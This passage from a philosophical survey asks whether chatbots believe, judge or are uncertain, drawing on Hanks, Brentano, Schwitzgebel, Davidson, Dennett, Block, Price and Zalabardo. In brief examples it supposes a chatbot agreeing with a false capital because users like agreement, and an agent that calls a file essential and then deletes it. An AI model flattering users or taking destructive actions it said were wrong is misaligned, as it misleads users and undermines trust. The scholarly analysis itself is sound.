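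Reiland prefers to keep the view that predicating involves commitment, but without cancellation. He thinks that someone who can judge that Canberra is the capital can also grasp that type of judgement without making it, just as she can think of a city without saying anything about it. The traveller grasps the proposition when she says "if", and judges it in the next line. Ghalbi objects that this deals with clauses inside longer sentences but not with acts that represent something without committing anyone to it. The objection depends on the difference between fearing that a dog will bite and fearing a proposition, as someone might fear a spider. Grasping is like fearing a proposition, because it takes the proposition as an object and doesn't represent the world as being any way. But someone who supposes that Canberra is the capital does seem to represent Canberra as the capital. If all predicating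 involves commitment, Reiland still needs something to cancel hers.

Part of the difficulty is that "judge" can express two concepts, which Reiland distinguishes. In the thin sense, to judge is just to represent something as being a certain way. In the richer sense, it is to settle a question in light of one's evidence. A contestant who guesses that Canberra is the capital of Australia judges only in the thin sense. Thin judging is part of guessing, hypothesising and every other act with propositional content, just as saying something is part of both asserting and conjecturing it. A thin judgement can be false, but it cannot be irrational for lack of evidence. It can also happen without the person doing anything. When a stick in water looks bent, some mechanism in the visual system may have classified it as bent.

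Hanks's claim that content requires commitment is much easier to believe about thin judging. Reading the claim this way might also weaken the charge of contradiction, since someone who knows that the stick is straight can still see it as bent without being irrational. But it would be odd if everyone who denied anything were in a state like a visual illusion.

### Brentano on believing in things

Mendelovici rejects the usual separation of attitude from content for a different reason. She proposes that attitudes are part of what we represent, so wanting Canberra to be the capital might mean representing its being the capital as good. Belief may need no such addition, because she thinks acceptance has to be the default. If representing something were by default only entertaining it, adding "and this is true" would not turn it into a belief, since we can also merely entertain the thought that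 something is true. So entertaining must involve cancelling an acceptance, which is close to Hanks's position.

Mendelovici moves the attitude into the content, but the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano treated existence as part of the attitude. Kriegel's *Belief-that and Belief-in* reconstructs and develops his theory. According to Brentano, a child who believes in Santa Claus has just Santa Claus in mind, and the commitment to his existence lies in the attitude of believing in him. Brentano thought the usual description, that the child believes that Santa Claus exists, gets this backwards. He held that disbelieving in something is an equally basic attitude, and that every judgment is one or the other. To judge that some dogs are cute is to believe in a cute dog, and to judge that all dogs are cute is to disbelieve in a dog that isn't.

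Kriegel's example of a judgement about a particular thing is that Beyoncé is famous, which the theory treats as a belief in a famous Beyoncé. Similarly, the traveller who judges that Canberra is the capital of Australia believes in a capital-Canberra. The phrase is awkward, and so is the metaphysics, since Brentano took Beyoncé and famous-Beyoncé to be two things in the same place. But the theory handles the traveller's inference well. Her first line expresses disbelief in a capital-Canberra without a French embassy, which doesn't commit her to the existence of anything. Her second expresses belief in a capital-Canberra. The same capital-Canberra figures in both lines, and together they lead her to believe in a Canberra with a French embassy. Similarly, in Kriegel's example, someone who believes in a party and disbelieves in a party without booze comes to believe in booze.

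Kriegel's main argument for putting existence in the attitude is that we can contemplate something before we accept it. Suppose someone tells you that some starveling is immasked. You work out that this means a starving person wearing a mask, and you think of such a person without any view on whether there is one. Then you reflect that so many people are hungry that at least one is probably wearing a mask. What you have in mind has stayed the same, so the new commitment must come from the attitude. A defender of propositions could reply that you first entertained and then believed the proposition that there is such a person. Brentano's further reason for doing without propositions is economy. If all judgements can be paraphrased as beliefs and disbeliefs in things, we need not suppose that there are also propositions, or explain what holds them together.

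Brentano therefore agrees with Frege that the content is neutral, but denies that it is a proposition. A capital-Canberra is neither true nor false, any more than Santa Claus is. Only believing or disbelieving in it can be correct or incorrect. On this view, the attitude supplies part of what we ordinarily report as the thing judged.

The theory does less well with "The capital is Canberra or Sydney". A schoolchild can think this without believing in either a capital-Canberra or a capital-Sydney. On Brentano's treatment of "or", she disbelieves in a combination of two judgements, a correct disbelief in a capital-Canberra and a correct disbelief in a capital-Sydney. Kriegel concedes that children can have such thoughts before they can understand anything so complicated. The problem has the same source as Hanks's. If denying is an attitude, a denial inside a longer sentence needs special treatment,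 because nobody is denying anything there.

Kriegel also admits that Brentano cannot explain why anyone who can judge that Mary loves John can also judge that John loves Mary, the pattern that led Fodor to posit inner sentences. On Brentano's account, the first judgment is belief in a John-loving Mary and the second is belief in a Mary-loving John, and these two objects have no obvious parts in common. Kriegel suggests that links between our concepts might explain the pattern, as they explain why someone who fears a Rottweiler thereby fears a dog, but nobody has worked this out.

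### Belief, supposition, role or forecast

Suppose a researcher finds a state in a chatbot that carries the content "Canberra is the capital". The state might be a belief, or a supposition the user asked for. It might be part of a character's line in a story, which raises the separate question of whose belief, if anyone's, the line expresses. Or it might be a forecast of what the writer of the text will say next. If a school essay has already put Australia's parliament next to the Sydney Opera House, a good forecast would switch to "Sydney", while a belief about Australia should not change.

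The forecast differs from the other cases in content as well as attitude, because it is about a writer rather than a city. So even on the usual view, researchers may be unable to settle the content first and the attitude later. The same state could be a belief about what people write or a supposition about Australia, and researchers would have to work out both content and attitude together from the state's effects on the rest of the system.

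An assertion can also serve a purpose other than getting things right. In *Judgment*, Ball describes Ernest Sosa's distinction between affirming something to answer a question correctly and affirming it for a practical end, as when athletes tell themselves "you can do it". A chatbot that agreed that Sydney is the capital of Australia because users like agreement would be closer to affirming for a practical end.

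Chalmers notes that existing methods for reading a model's states do little to distinguish between attitudes. Probes apply to belief-like states, and it is not obvious how to extend them to a system's goals or probabilities without independent information about what these are.

In 1992, the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished accepting a claim from believing it. To accept something, in his sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, as a barrister might accept her client's innocence without believing it. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to tell acceptance from belief, because a state of mere acceptance could shape a model's output and appear across many subjects, and so pass the usual tests for belief. Researchers also train such probes on ambiguous labels. Most of the sentences they label true are also reasonable, or widely believed by experts, and a probe might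 be detecting one of those properties instead.

Telling the two apart requires varying what is at stake, which standard sets of true and false sentences don't do. Friedman and Duede think that designing a set that does this and is suitable for probing would be a research project in itself.

This is a good objection to probing a model on a fixed list of sentences, but a weaker one to probes in general. A researcher could keep the same probe and vary the prompt to change what depends on the answer, for example from a pub quiz to a legal document to a game in which the user has decreed that Sydney is the capital. If the reading changed with the stakes while the evidence stayed the same, that would suggest the probe was tracking acceptance rather than belief. Friedman and Duede want to combine internal tools with observation of behaviour in many settings. But they also mention that, on some theories,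 a person's beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different beliefs. If so, a reading that changed with the context could still be tracking belief.

### What an uncertain machine would need

Doubt raises similar problems. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, distinguishes uncertain information from an uncertain system. A man may be completely sure that there are intelligent aliens on some distant planet, although his evidence leaves the question open. Someone else may doubt that he could learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that he could. Rosa asks when an AI system is itself uncertain, rather than just having inconclusive data.

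Rosa argues that some uncertainty is not an attitude to a proposition. Maria, a young pupil, knows that the solar system has eight planets but has not yet learned what they are. Her teacher asks which is the largest. Maria understands the question and is uncertain about the answer, but she has no attitude to the proposition that Jupiter is the largest, because she has no concept of Jupiter. She also doesn't need to believe that she doesn't know, since small children and animals can be uncertain without thinking about their own minds. Rosa concludes that the content of her state is a question. Attitudes and contents therefore do not combine quite as freely as the usual view holds, since nobody can *believe* which planet is the largest.

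Storing a number is not enough to make a machine uncertain either. A medical program might store the pair ⟨p, 0.9⟩, where p is the claim that a patient has a certain disease. Rosa counts this as uncertainty only if it has the right effects. If asked whether the patient is free of the disease, the program should answer with a probability of 0.1, not 1. If it also stores ⟨q, 0.8⟩, where q is a claim independent of p, and follows the rules of probability, it will assign p and q together a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It was then implicitly uncertain about the combination before anyone asked.

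Neural networks can be uncertain in a way that no single number records. Rosa imagines a network that classifies some bears as mammals but outputs neither "mammal" nor "not a mammal" for others. Its weights leave open whether all bears are mammals, so it is undecided about particular bears. A network that could output only "mammal" or "not a mammal" could not be uncertain in this way, because it would have to give one of these answers every time.

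The harder case is a network that gives p a probability of 0.85 inside a larger program that treats anything above 0.8 as true. The program states p without qualification and reasons from it. Rosa thinks it is simpler to say that the whole system is not uncertain than to say that it is uncertain but ignores its uncertainty, because nothing in it plays the role of uncertainty, such as making it hesitate. If we called the system uncertain, we would have to explain why it shares the network's uncertainty here but not when it overrules the network in favour of another component that is certain.

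A chatbot's next-token probabilities are in a similar position. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" 0.85 and "Sydney" 0.1, and the split reflects rival answers rather than different phrasings of one answer. If the program picks "Canberra" and then writes a confident paragraph about embassies, the system is not uncertain by Rosa's standard. It would be uncertain if the same split led it to hedge, look up the answer or check before booking a flight. The standard needs careful use, because a system can act boldly in one respect and cautiously in another. A doctor who is 85% sure of a diagnosis may prescribe a drug without hesitating and still order another test, and we would call her uncertain because of the test.

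### If content depends on commitment

If Hanks is right, it is hard to maintain the popular view that chatbots represent a great deal but believe nothing. A system that never committed itself to anything would not represent anything truly or falsely. A probe might find activations for "Canberra" and "capital" with matching markers, but without commitment they would still be only a list. For Hanks, supposing and role-playing are cases in which something cancels commitment, so a system that could really do either would also have to be capable of commitment.

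Researchers could look for signs of this by comparing what happens in a model when it reads "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Suppose that Canberra is the capital of Australia". Hanks's account suggests that the model would join the parts in the same way both times, and that something extra would limit the effects in the second case. Soames's account suggests that the extra ingredient would appear in the first case, where the model takes the sentence to be true. The result would be interesting but probably not decisive, since a philosopher could describe the same mechanism either as adding a limit in the second case or as removing an ingredient present in the first. Someone who followed Brentano would look instead for a state that stands for a capital-Canberra and a sign that the system accepts or rejects it. The experiments in which researchers swapped one country for another without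 disturbing Alice fit Brentano's view less well, because they suggest that a model builds its contents from reusable parts.

Even if all content involves commitment, a machine need not believe everything it represents. Hanks's argument requires only thin judging, which can happen without reasons or evidence. Belief usually lasts longer than a judgment of this kind. Reiland quotes H. H. Price's example of a man who believes throughout January and February that Oxford will win the boat race, although he seldom thinks about it. On Price's analysis, roughly, the man believes this because he would judge it true whenever he considered the question. A chatbot asked for the capital of Australia might judge, in the thin sense, that it is Canberra without believing it, if a slightly different wording would have led it to judge that the capital is Sydney.

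## Can belief consist in dispositions or in being interpretable?

A representationalist would say that Price's man, who expects Oxford to win the boat race, stores this information somewhere in his mind. Dispositionalists care about how he would act and react, for example by betting on Oxford, and interpretationists care about how well the belief makes sense of what he does. Neither group thinks it matters what he stores, or how.

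### From Ryle to Schwitzgebel

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave dispositionalism its best-known early statement in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Someone who believes the ice on a pond is dangerously thin tends to say so, agree when others say so, skate warily, shudder and imagine accidents. Ryle thought having the belief is having such tendencies, and he saw no need for a further state behind them.

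The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes two standard objections to defining belief by behaviour. Roderick Chisholm argued in 1957 that nobody can define a belief by outward behaviour alone. A woman who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off rain and wants to stay dry, so the definition has to mention the kinds of state it was supposed to explain. Critics also point out that some beliefs hardly show in behaviour. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to act as if he approved. Most later dispositionalists therefore stopped trying to reduce belief to behaviour. They mention other mental states freely and include private reactions, such as the Muscovite's silent disapproval, among the dispositions that make up a belief.

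Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends superficialism, the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface. As a wide dispositionalist, he counts dispositions to behave, to draw conclusions and to have experiences as surface facts. Brain states and low-level architecture lie below the surface. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. These dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Someone with this belief might still praise a sensitive friend's new dungarees, or wear some herself to put off a suitor.

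Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever was in their head. The comparison also explains why some questions about belief have no yes-or-no answer. A man who is talkative at work and silent at parties is an extravert in some respects, and no hidden fact settles whether he "really" is one. Similarly, someone who calls plaid dungarees hideous and never buys them, but is secretly delighted whenever he sees a pair, is an in-between case.

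Schwitzgebel's main argument is practical. Suppose that Trina believes dungarees are hideous, and that Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different inner architecture, so a strict theorist says Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would want a word for what the two have in common, and we would use it for every new acquaintance whose inner architecture we hadn't examined. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" is already that word. A representationalist could object that fool's gold glitters like gold but isn't gold. But a jeweller can tell the two apart by testing them, and the difference matters to buyers, whereas Jordan will always act, think and feel as Trina would.

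*AI Wellbeing* objects that Schwitzgebel gives no argument for including dispositions to have experiences. On his account, a system without experiences could at best be an in-between believer. He does give a reason in the superficialism article, where he says that we care what our friends feel about things as well as what they do. This is a good reason for "belief" to cover feelings when we talk about friends, but a weaker one when we talk about delivery robots. Schwitzgebel says he has no strong objection to a version of the account that counts only behaviour.

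### Belief with an asterisk

For machines, Schwitzgebel offers belief*, which leaves out experience. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often says so when the point is relevant, and rarely denies it or claims not to know. It must also combine the point with its other beliefs* to reach conclusions relevant to what it is writing. This behavior must stay fairly stable unless new evidence turns up. Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves the conditions vague, as they are for people.

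In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes said yes, sometimes said no, and sometimes declined to choose until he pressed it. He also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, explaining that manganese is number 25 and iron is number 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel doubts that the models had beliefs* on these matters. Their answers were consistent about Paris being the capital of France. When he suggested to GPT-4 that the capital is Nice, it contradicted him, and it could recommend places to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital.

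Newer models have long replaced these, so the examples are more useful for showing how to apply the idea than for describing current chatbots. They also show that the question is about particular beliefs. Claude may well have believed* that manganese is element 25 while having no belief* about which element is two places to its right, just as a student can know every date in a list and still mix up the order of two events.

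Schwitzgebel expects talk of belief to become unavoidable with robots. Suppose a nursing robot left some pills in a drawer yesterday, and someone has secretly moved them. At pill time the robot rolls to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether somebody moved them. Anyone would explain this by saying that the robot thought the pills were there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will stop pronouncing the asterisk, and that the question whether robots "really" believe will come to seem a quibble. He is predicting a change in what "belief" means. In the word's present sense, he says, such robots would be in-between cases at best.

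### Assigning beliefs and desires together

Interpretationists explain belief in terms of how an observer could interpret a system. Donald Davidson imagined an observer meeting a being who speaks a wholly unfamiliar language. What the being says depends both on what its words mean and on what it thinks, so the observer has to work out both at once. She can do this only by assuming that it is mostly right about its surroundings, since she can recognise mistakes only against a background of true beliefs. For Davidson, a being has beliefs if an observer could in principle interpret it in this way.

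David Lewis set a similar problem in 1974. Suppose we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. According to Lewis, the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl must be roughly those that someone with his life history ought to have, and they must make his behaviour reasonable.

Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction. We can predict a diver's path through the air from physics, and a jogger's rising pulse from what hearts are for. But to predict that a woman will board up her windows, telephone her relatives and stock up on food, it helps to suppose that she believes a hurricane is coming and wants to be safe. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. For him, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is complicated in terms of its physics or design but follows a fairly simple pattern when we treat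 it as a rational agent. He thinks beliefs are real in the way the equator is. There is no line on the ground, but some countries do lie on the equator.

Goldstein and Lederman follow this tradition in asking whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald stress that on such a view, whether the attitudes explain the behaviour and whether the system has them are the same question. The view doesn't require finding a neuron that corresponds to each belief, and the system need not be conscious or even intelligent. How good the predictions must be is then partly a statistical question.

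Suppose a travel program books a flight to Canberra for a customer who wants to visit the French embassy in Australia. An interpreter can explain the booking by saying that the program believes the embassy is in Canberra and wants to help, or equally well by saying that it believes the embassy is in Sydney and wants the customer to miss it. Davidson and Lewis would both favour the first interpretation, because it gives the program a true belief and a sensible aim. Further behaviour, such as giving the embassy's correct street address, would usually support it too.

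Degrees of belief are harder to pin down. Suppose the program could have looked up the embassy first, at the cost of a short delay. Let p be its credence that the embassy is in Canberra, and let w be how many times worse it considers a wrong booking than the delay. If it is rational, it will book without checking when

(1 − p) × w < 1

A program that is almost sure (p = 0.98) and gives mistakes a large weight (w = 40) has an expected loss of 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, so it books at once. A program that is barely convinced (p = 0.6) and gives mistakes a small weight (w = 2) also books at once, because its expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Doubling both weights doesn't help to tell the programs apart, because both losses rise to 1.6 and both programs check.

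A bet might distinguish a credence of 0.98 from one of 0.6. The interpreter could offer the program a choice between a reward if the embassy is in Canberra and an 80% chance of the same reward. A program with a credence of 0.98 should bet on Canberra, and one with a credence of 0.6 should take the 80% chance. But this test assumes that the reward is worth the same to the program wherever the embassy is, and an interpreter who allowed strange enough desires could still explain either choice with either credence. Davidson and Dennett accept that if two assignments fit all the evidence equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. This is easy to accept when the assignments differ slightly, but harder when only one of them makes the program nearly certain. Lewis's requirement that desires be sensible rules out many of the strange assignments, though someone has to decide what counts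 as sensible for a program.

### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is a problem for both accounts. Its programmers have listed every conversation that could take place within a certain time and written a sensible reply for each point in each conversation. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply. Nobody could tell it from an intelligent person in that time, but it seems to believe nothing, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

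No such machine could exist. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, a conversation of 100 tokens could go in 10^100 ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A language model therefore can't be Block's machine, although it might answer a very common question about Paris much as that machine would. But an account of what belief *is* should also be right about imaginary cases.

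Some philosophers accept that the machine would believe things. Schwitzgebel says that on behaviourist and interpretationist views, even a being made of solid balsa wood would find plaid dungarees hideous if it always acted as if it did. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that the right pattern of inputs and outputs is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever structure produces it. Schwitzgebel himself holds that a full believer also needs the right experiences, so he can deny that the machine is one if it has none. Another possible reply is to add a condition that excludes stored answers. This concedes that inner workings matter to some extent, but it concedes much less than accepting Fodor's inner sentences would.

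Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, avoid the problem by treating behaviour only as evidence of belief. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could conceivably be in the same position. Similarly, they argue, the mere possibility of Block's machine doesn't weaken the evidence that a chatbot understands us. This is right, but it gives up the claim that belief consists in the behaviour, so it doesn't help dispositionalists or interpretationists.

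### When most of the behaviour is talk

A person who believes that the pills are in the drawer acts on that belief by going to the drawer, but a chatbot only produces text. *AI Deception* (2023) concedes that language models therefore seem a poor fit for theories that tie belief to action. Schwitzgebel notes that if believing requires bodily action, a text-only system could never believe anything.

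*AI Deception* replies that a system can answer the same question in many ways, so its choice among them also needs an explanation, such as a goal of being honest. Goldstein and Levinstein look to games for something closer to ordinary action, and they think language models' behaviour there suggests plans rich enough for beliefs and desires. People can also hold beliefs without acting on them: someone who has recently become paralysed keeps her beliefs, and an American who never travels can believe that there is a church in Nice. But these people have acted on many of their other beliefs, whereas the doubt about a text-only model concerns all its beliefs.

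Many systems now run programs and use websites as well as talk, so we can compare their words with their actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which models' statements fit badly with what they do as agents. Suppose an agent says that a file is essential and then deletes it while tidying up. A dispositionalist would count the deletion against the agent's having the belief, as with a person who insists that the ice is thin and then skates across it. An interpretationist could look for another explanation, perhaps that the agent wanted to finish quickly, but would have to accept that it lacked the belief if no such explanation predicted its behaviour.

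### Do these accounts find too many beliefs?

*How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* objects that interpretationism ascribes mental states far too freely. It lets us say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, and that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat. These descriptions fit the behaviour, but DeVita thinks they are false, because the machines have nothing like the states that underlie knowing and wanting in animals. He suspects that our ability to read minds evolved for use on other humans and misfires when a machine produces human-sounding text.

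Dennett's condition deals with some of these cases. If "it turns when it hits a wall" predicts the vacuum cleaner's behavior well enough, we gain little by adding a desire for clean floors. He accepts that a good chess program has beliefs, because nobody could predict its moves by working through its code. Chalmers more cautiously says that a system we can interpret this way has "quasi-beliefs", which may or may not be genuine beliefs. DeVita finds this hollow and fears that it would lead researchers to miss whatever is distinctive about a machine's states.

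DeVita himself proposes describing systems without psychological words. In a "K-state", a query leads the system to search its stored information and give a true answer. A "B-state" is similar but attaches a certainty between 0 and 1. These terms avoid suggesting a human psychology, but they still depend on interpretation, because DeVita says a system has such a state only if it can be interpreted as handling information in roughly this way. Block's machine, which also finds a stored answer to each query, would seem to qualify for K-states.

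In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that when we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the text that people have written. He warned that everyday shorthand such as "the model knows" is harmless as long as we remember this, but becomes misleading when the system seems very human. He thought that belief in the full sense requires being able to revise one's opinions in light of evidence from the world. Many readers took him to mean that a model is only a word predictor. He rejected this interpretation in a 2024 note, explaining that he was concerned with how we use words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later work, and not with what the systems ultimately are.

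On the point about evidence, Cappelen and Dever reply that someone who learns only from other people can still check one report against another. Many chatbots can also search the web or run a test and change their answer, so Shanahan's requirement now counts more against the bare model than against the products built on it. His advice about words still applies to both. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly recommends keeping "belief" for carefully specified functional roles. Belief* is such a role, so a dispositionalist can follow this advice and still say a good deal about what a machine believes*.

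### Starting from what chatbots plainly do

Cappelen and Dever think such caution is misplaced. They begin with simple observations, for example that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France and tells us that it is Paris. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They add that answering is an action, that actions require intentions, and that intentions require goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, though they leave consciousness aside.

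Some philosophers argue that we don't need to start with a theory of belief. Biologists found frogs long before anyone could say what makes something a frog, and we find out whether someone speaks Mandarin by getting Mandarin speakers to talk to them. These philosophers also argue that people can tell what has a mind with well over 99% accuracy. The simple chatbot ELIZA fooled some people in the 1960s, but not for long.

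That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was human, so we could have scored over 99% just by recognising people. Engineers have since trained machines on human text to produce more like it, and a method that relied on fluent conversation would fail on these machines. Cappelen and Dever consider this worry and reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very unusual bodies, but fiction writers tell us that those creatures have minds.

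They also argue that people mean what they say about chatbots. Someone who says that her refrigerator is angry will take it back if challenged, but someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did. This is good evidence that she isn't speaking loosely, but not that the chatbot believes anything, since a driver would also insist that his satnav told him to turn left.

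ChatGPT 3.5 once named a man who had supposedly walked across the English Channel on the exposed seabed, and then said that nobody could do it. Cappelen and Dever argue that such mistakes don't show that chatbots lack beliefs, since eight-year-olds also contradict themselves and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the mistakes that a chatbot has no mind at all, but it leaves open whether ChatGPT believed what it said about the Channel. By Schwitzgebel's standards, it probably had no belief* on the matter. Cappelen and Dever's own rough account of how chatbots form beliefs, on which ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it, would need a similar stability condition.

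### Can we explain the beliefs away?

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common arguments that a chatbot's apparent beliefs are an illusion. In one, critics argue that models that fail when someone slightly rewords a problem have probably memorised the answers, like a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's.

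Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make systematic mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. It is also unclear how closely a state must resemble a human belief to count as one. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but philosophers disagree about whether a state without that discomfort could still be a belief. These replies show that one failure proves little, but they don't help much if a system fails in many unrelated ways. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of failure would be strong evidence that a system lacks a belief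 or an ability.

The other argument, which Millière and Buckner also reject, is that a chatbot only predicts tokens, so we don't need beliefs to explain what it says. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that both explanations can be true. A woman's neurons explain why she reaches for her umbrella, and so does her belief that it will rain. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a reasoning task. "It predicts tokens" would fit any output, whereas "it believes that the embassy is in Canberra" lets us anticipate its response when a customer asks for a flight. They make an exception for consciousness. When a model says that it has feelings, its training on human descriptions of feelings plausibly explains this completely, and competes with the explanation that it has them.

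They conclude that we may cautiously attribute a state such as belief to a chatbot when it satisfies a plausible and undemanding account of that state. Their example is Fodor's account. They say that even if it leaves out much of human belief, it picks out a simpler mental state that a machine could really have, which they call "F-belief". But a system has an F-belief only if some inner state has the right content and the right effects, and conversation alone can't establish that. Someone who relied on Dennett's account instead wouldn't have to look inside the machine, but would have to say that Block's machine has beliefs too.

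## Can judgement be explained by use and commitment instead of representation?

Someone who explains belief by dispositions can still hold that "Canberra" means what it does because it stands for a city. Some philosophers also reject this explanation of meaning. They explain a sentence's content by what people do with it, such as reasoning from it, challenging it and holding one another to it. If this works, we might learn what a chatbot's sentence about Canberra means without first tracing a connection between the chatbot and the city.

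### Price and the sticker book

In *Two Readings of Representationalism*, the philosopher Huw Price imagines a children's book in which stickers of things like the Sydney Opera House and a koala each have a place in a picture. He thinks many philosophers treat true statements like these stickers and look for the fact that each one matches. This is trivial if philosophers allow any fact, because "Canberra is the capital" matches the fact that Canberra is the capital. It becomes hard if they allow only facts that natural science recognises. "Torture is indefensible" and "It will probably rain" can both seem true, but it is difficult to find scientific facts that they match.

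Some philosophers respond that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, and others that they are further facts beyond the natural ones. Still others say that moral statements are false, though perhaps useful. Expressivists hold that someone who says "Torture is indefensible" is expressing condemnation of torture rather than really describing anything. Simon Blackburn, whose version of expressivism is called quasi-realism, also tries to explain why we may still reason with such sentences and call them true.

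Price wants to extend expressivism to all statements. Most expressivists divide language into genuine descriptions and sentences that only look like descriptions. But they explain moral talk by what people use it for, and that explanation would work just as well if there were no genuine descriptions. So they could drop the idea that statements work by matching parts of the world. Price needs other arguments to show that they should. One is that truth may be too thin a notion to explain meaning, if calling "Canberra is the capital" true adds nothing to saying that Canberra is the capital. Another is that a theory that explains meaning by reference must also explain the word "refers", and it seems circular to do this by finding what "refers" refers to.

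Price also thinks philosophers confuse two kinds of representation. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank because the needle moves with the fuel. Price calls this e-representation ("e" for "environmental"). Something is an i-representation ("i" for "inferential" or "internalist") because of its role in a system of reasoning. Philosophers usually assume that a sentence has its role in reasoning in order to track something, as the gauge does. Price denies that any general tracking relation gives sentences their content. A statement about probability, for example, needs the right links to other such statements and to people's decisions. Someone who called rain almost certain but never took this into account when making plans would not be using "certain" as we do.

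Each kind of representation has its own kind of error. A fuel gauge that shows full when the tank is empty fails to match the fuel level as it usually does. Price treats truth as part of the practice of giving reasons, much as winning is part of chess. Speakers in this practice accept a standard beyond their own opinion, and someone who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia breaks one of its rules.

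The case against treating judgements as matching the world is strongest for morality and probability. It is weaker for "Canberra is the capital of Australia", because well-informed people would stop saying this if the Australian parliament moved the capital. Price can accept that they would, but he has to explain the sentence's content without relying on this link between what people say and where the capital is. A defender of reference could answer that people who act on the sentence arrive in the right city because "Canberra" names that city.

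### Zalabardo's middle position

In the review *Pragmatist Semantics, by José Zalabardo*, Price distinguishes two questions about a type of sentence: whether its function is to represent how things are, and whether relations between words and the world explain its meaning. Most philosophers answer both questions the same way. In his 2023 book, Zalabardo answers yes to the first and no to the second for statements about what people believe, what words mean, what is true and what is morally right.

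Zalabardo (2024), in *Précis of Pragmatist Semantics*, argues that sentences attributing beliefs get their meaning from the procedure by which speakers accept or reject them. Suppose a representationalist proposes that "believes that Canberra is the capital" refers to the property of having a certain inner sentence. Someone who doubts that believers have inner sentences could still attribute beliefs to people and mean what we mean by "believes". The representationalist might reply that people who know no chemistry refer to H₂O when they say "water". Zalabardo answers that they must at least apply "water" to whatever they take to be the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around them. He argues that no similar description ties "believes" to a property.

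Zalabardo bases the procedure for "believes" on Dennett's intentional stance, but keeps only the idea that we accept that someone has a belief if ascribing it helps to predict what she does. He drops Dennett's requirement that we ascribe the beliefs she ought to have. Without that requirement, nearly any behaviour fits many combinations of belief and desire, as it did with the program that booked a flight to Canberra. Zalabardo's solution draws on developmental psychology, where some research suggests that children first predict behaviour from goals alone, assuming that people will do whatever would in fact achieve them, and that adults turn to beliefs only when this fails. So if the program books a flight to Canberra for a customer who wants the French embassy, we need to mention only the goal. If it books one to Sydney, we say it thinks the embassy is there.

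For Zalabardo, the procedure determines what we mean by "believes", but not who believes what. His view therefore differs from interpretationism, which says that having a belief consists in being predictable in this way. Two people could apply the procedure faultlessly to a chatbot and reach opposite verdicts. In his view, they would mean the same thing and disagree about a fact, so one of them would be wrong, even if no procedure could settle which. This fits the feeling that there is a right answer about chatbots, but doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it.

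Zalabardo says that we call a sentence representational when we hold it to an absolute standard, which means that if we accept it, we think anyone who rejects it and means the same by it is wrong. Javier González de Prado objects that this is a shallow kind of representation, because even "Brussels sprouts are tasty" would qualify. In *Replies to my Critics* (2024), Zalabardo answers that it wouldn't, because he doesn't think people who dislike sprouts are mistaken. Price doubts that the standard is ever entirely absolute. He also thinks Zalabardo has replaced the old question of how words relate to a world that exists independently of them. That seems right, though Price is glad to drop the old question.

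Juan José Acero questions the account of belief, suggesting that we accept a statement about someone's beliefs because it captures how she sees the world, not because it predicts what she does. Zalabardo replies that this is circular, because how she sees the world is just what she believes. The choice matters for chatbots, since one could be highly predictable without having any view of the world.

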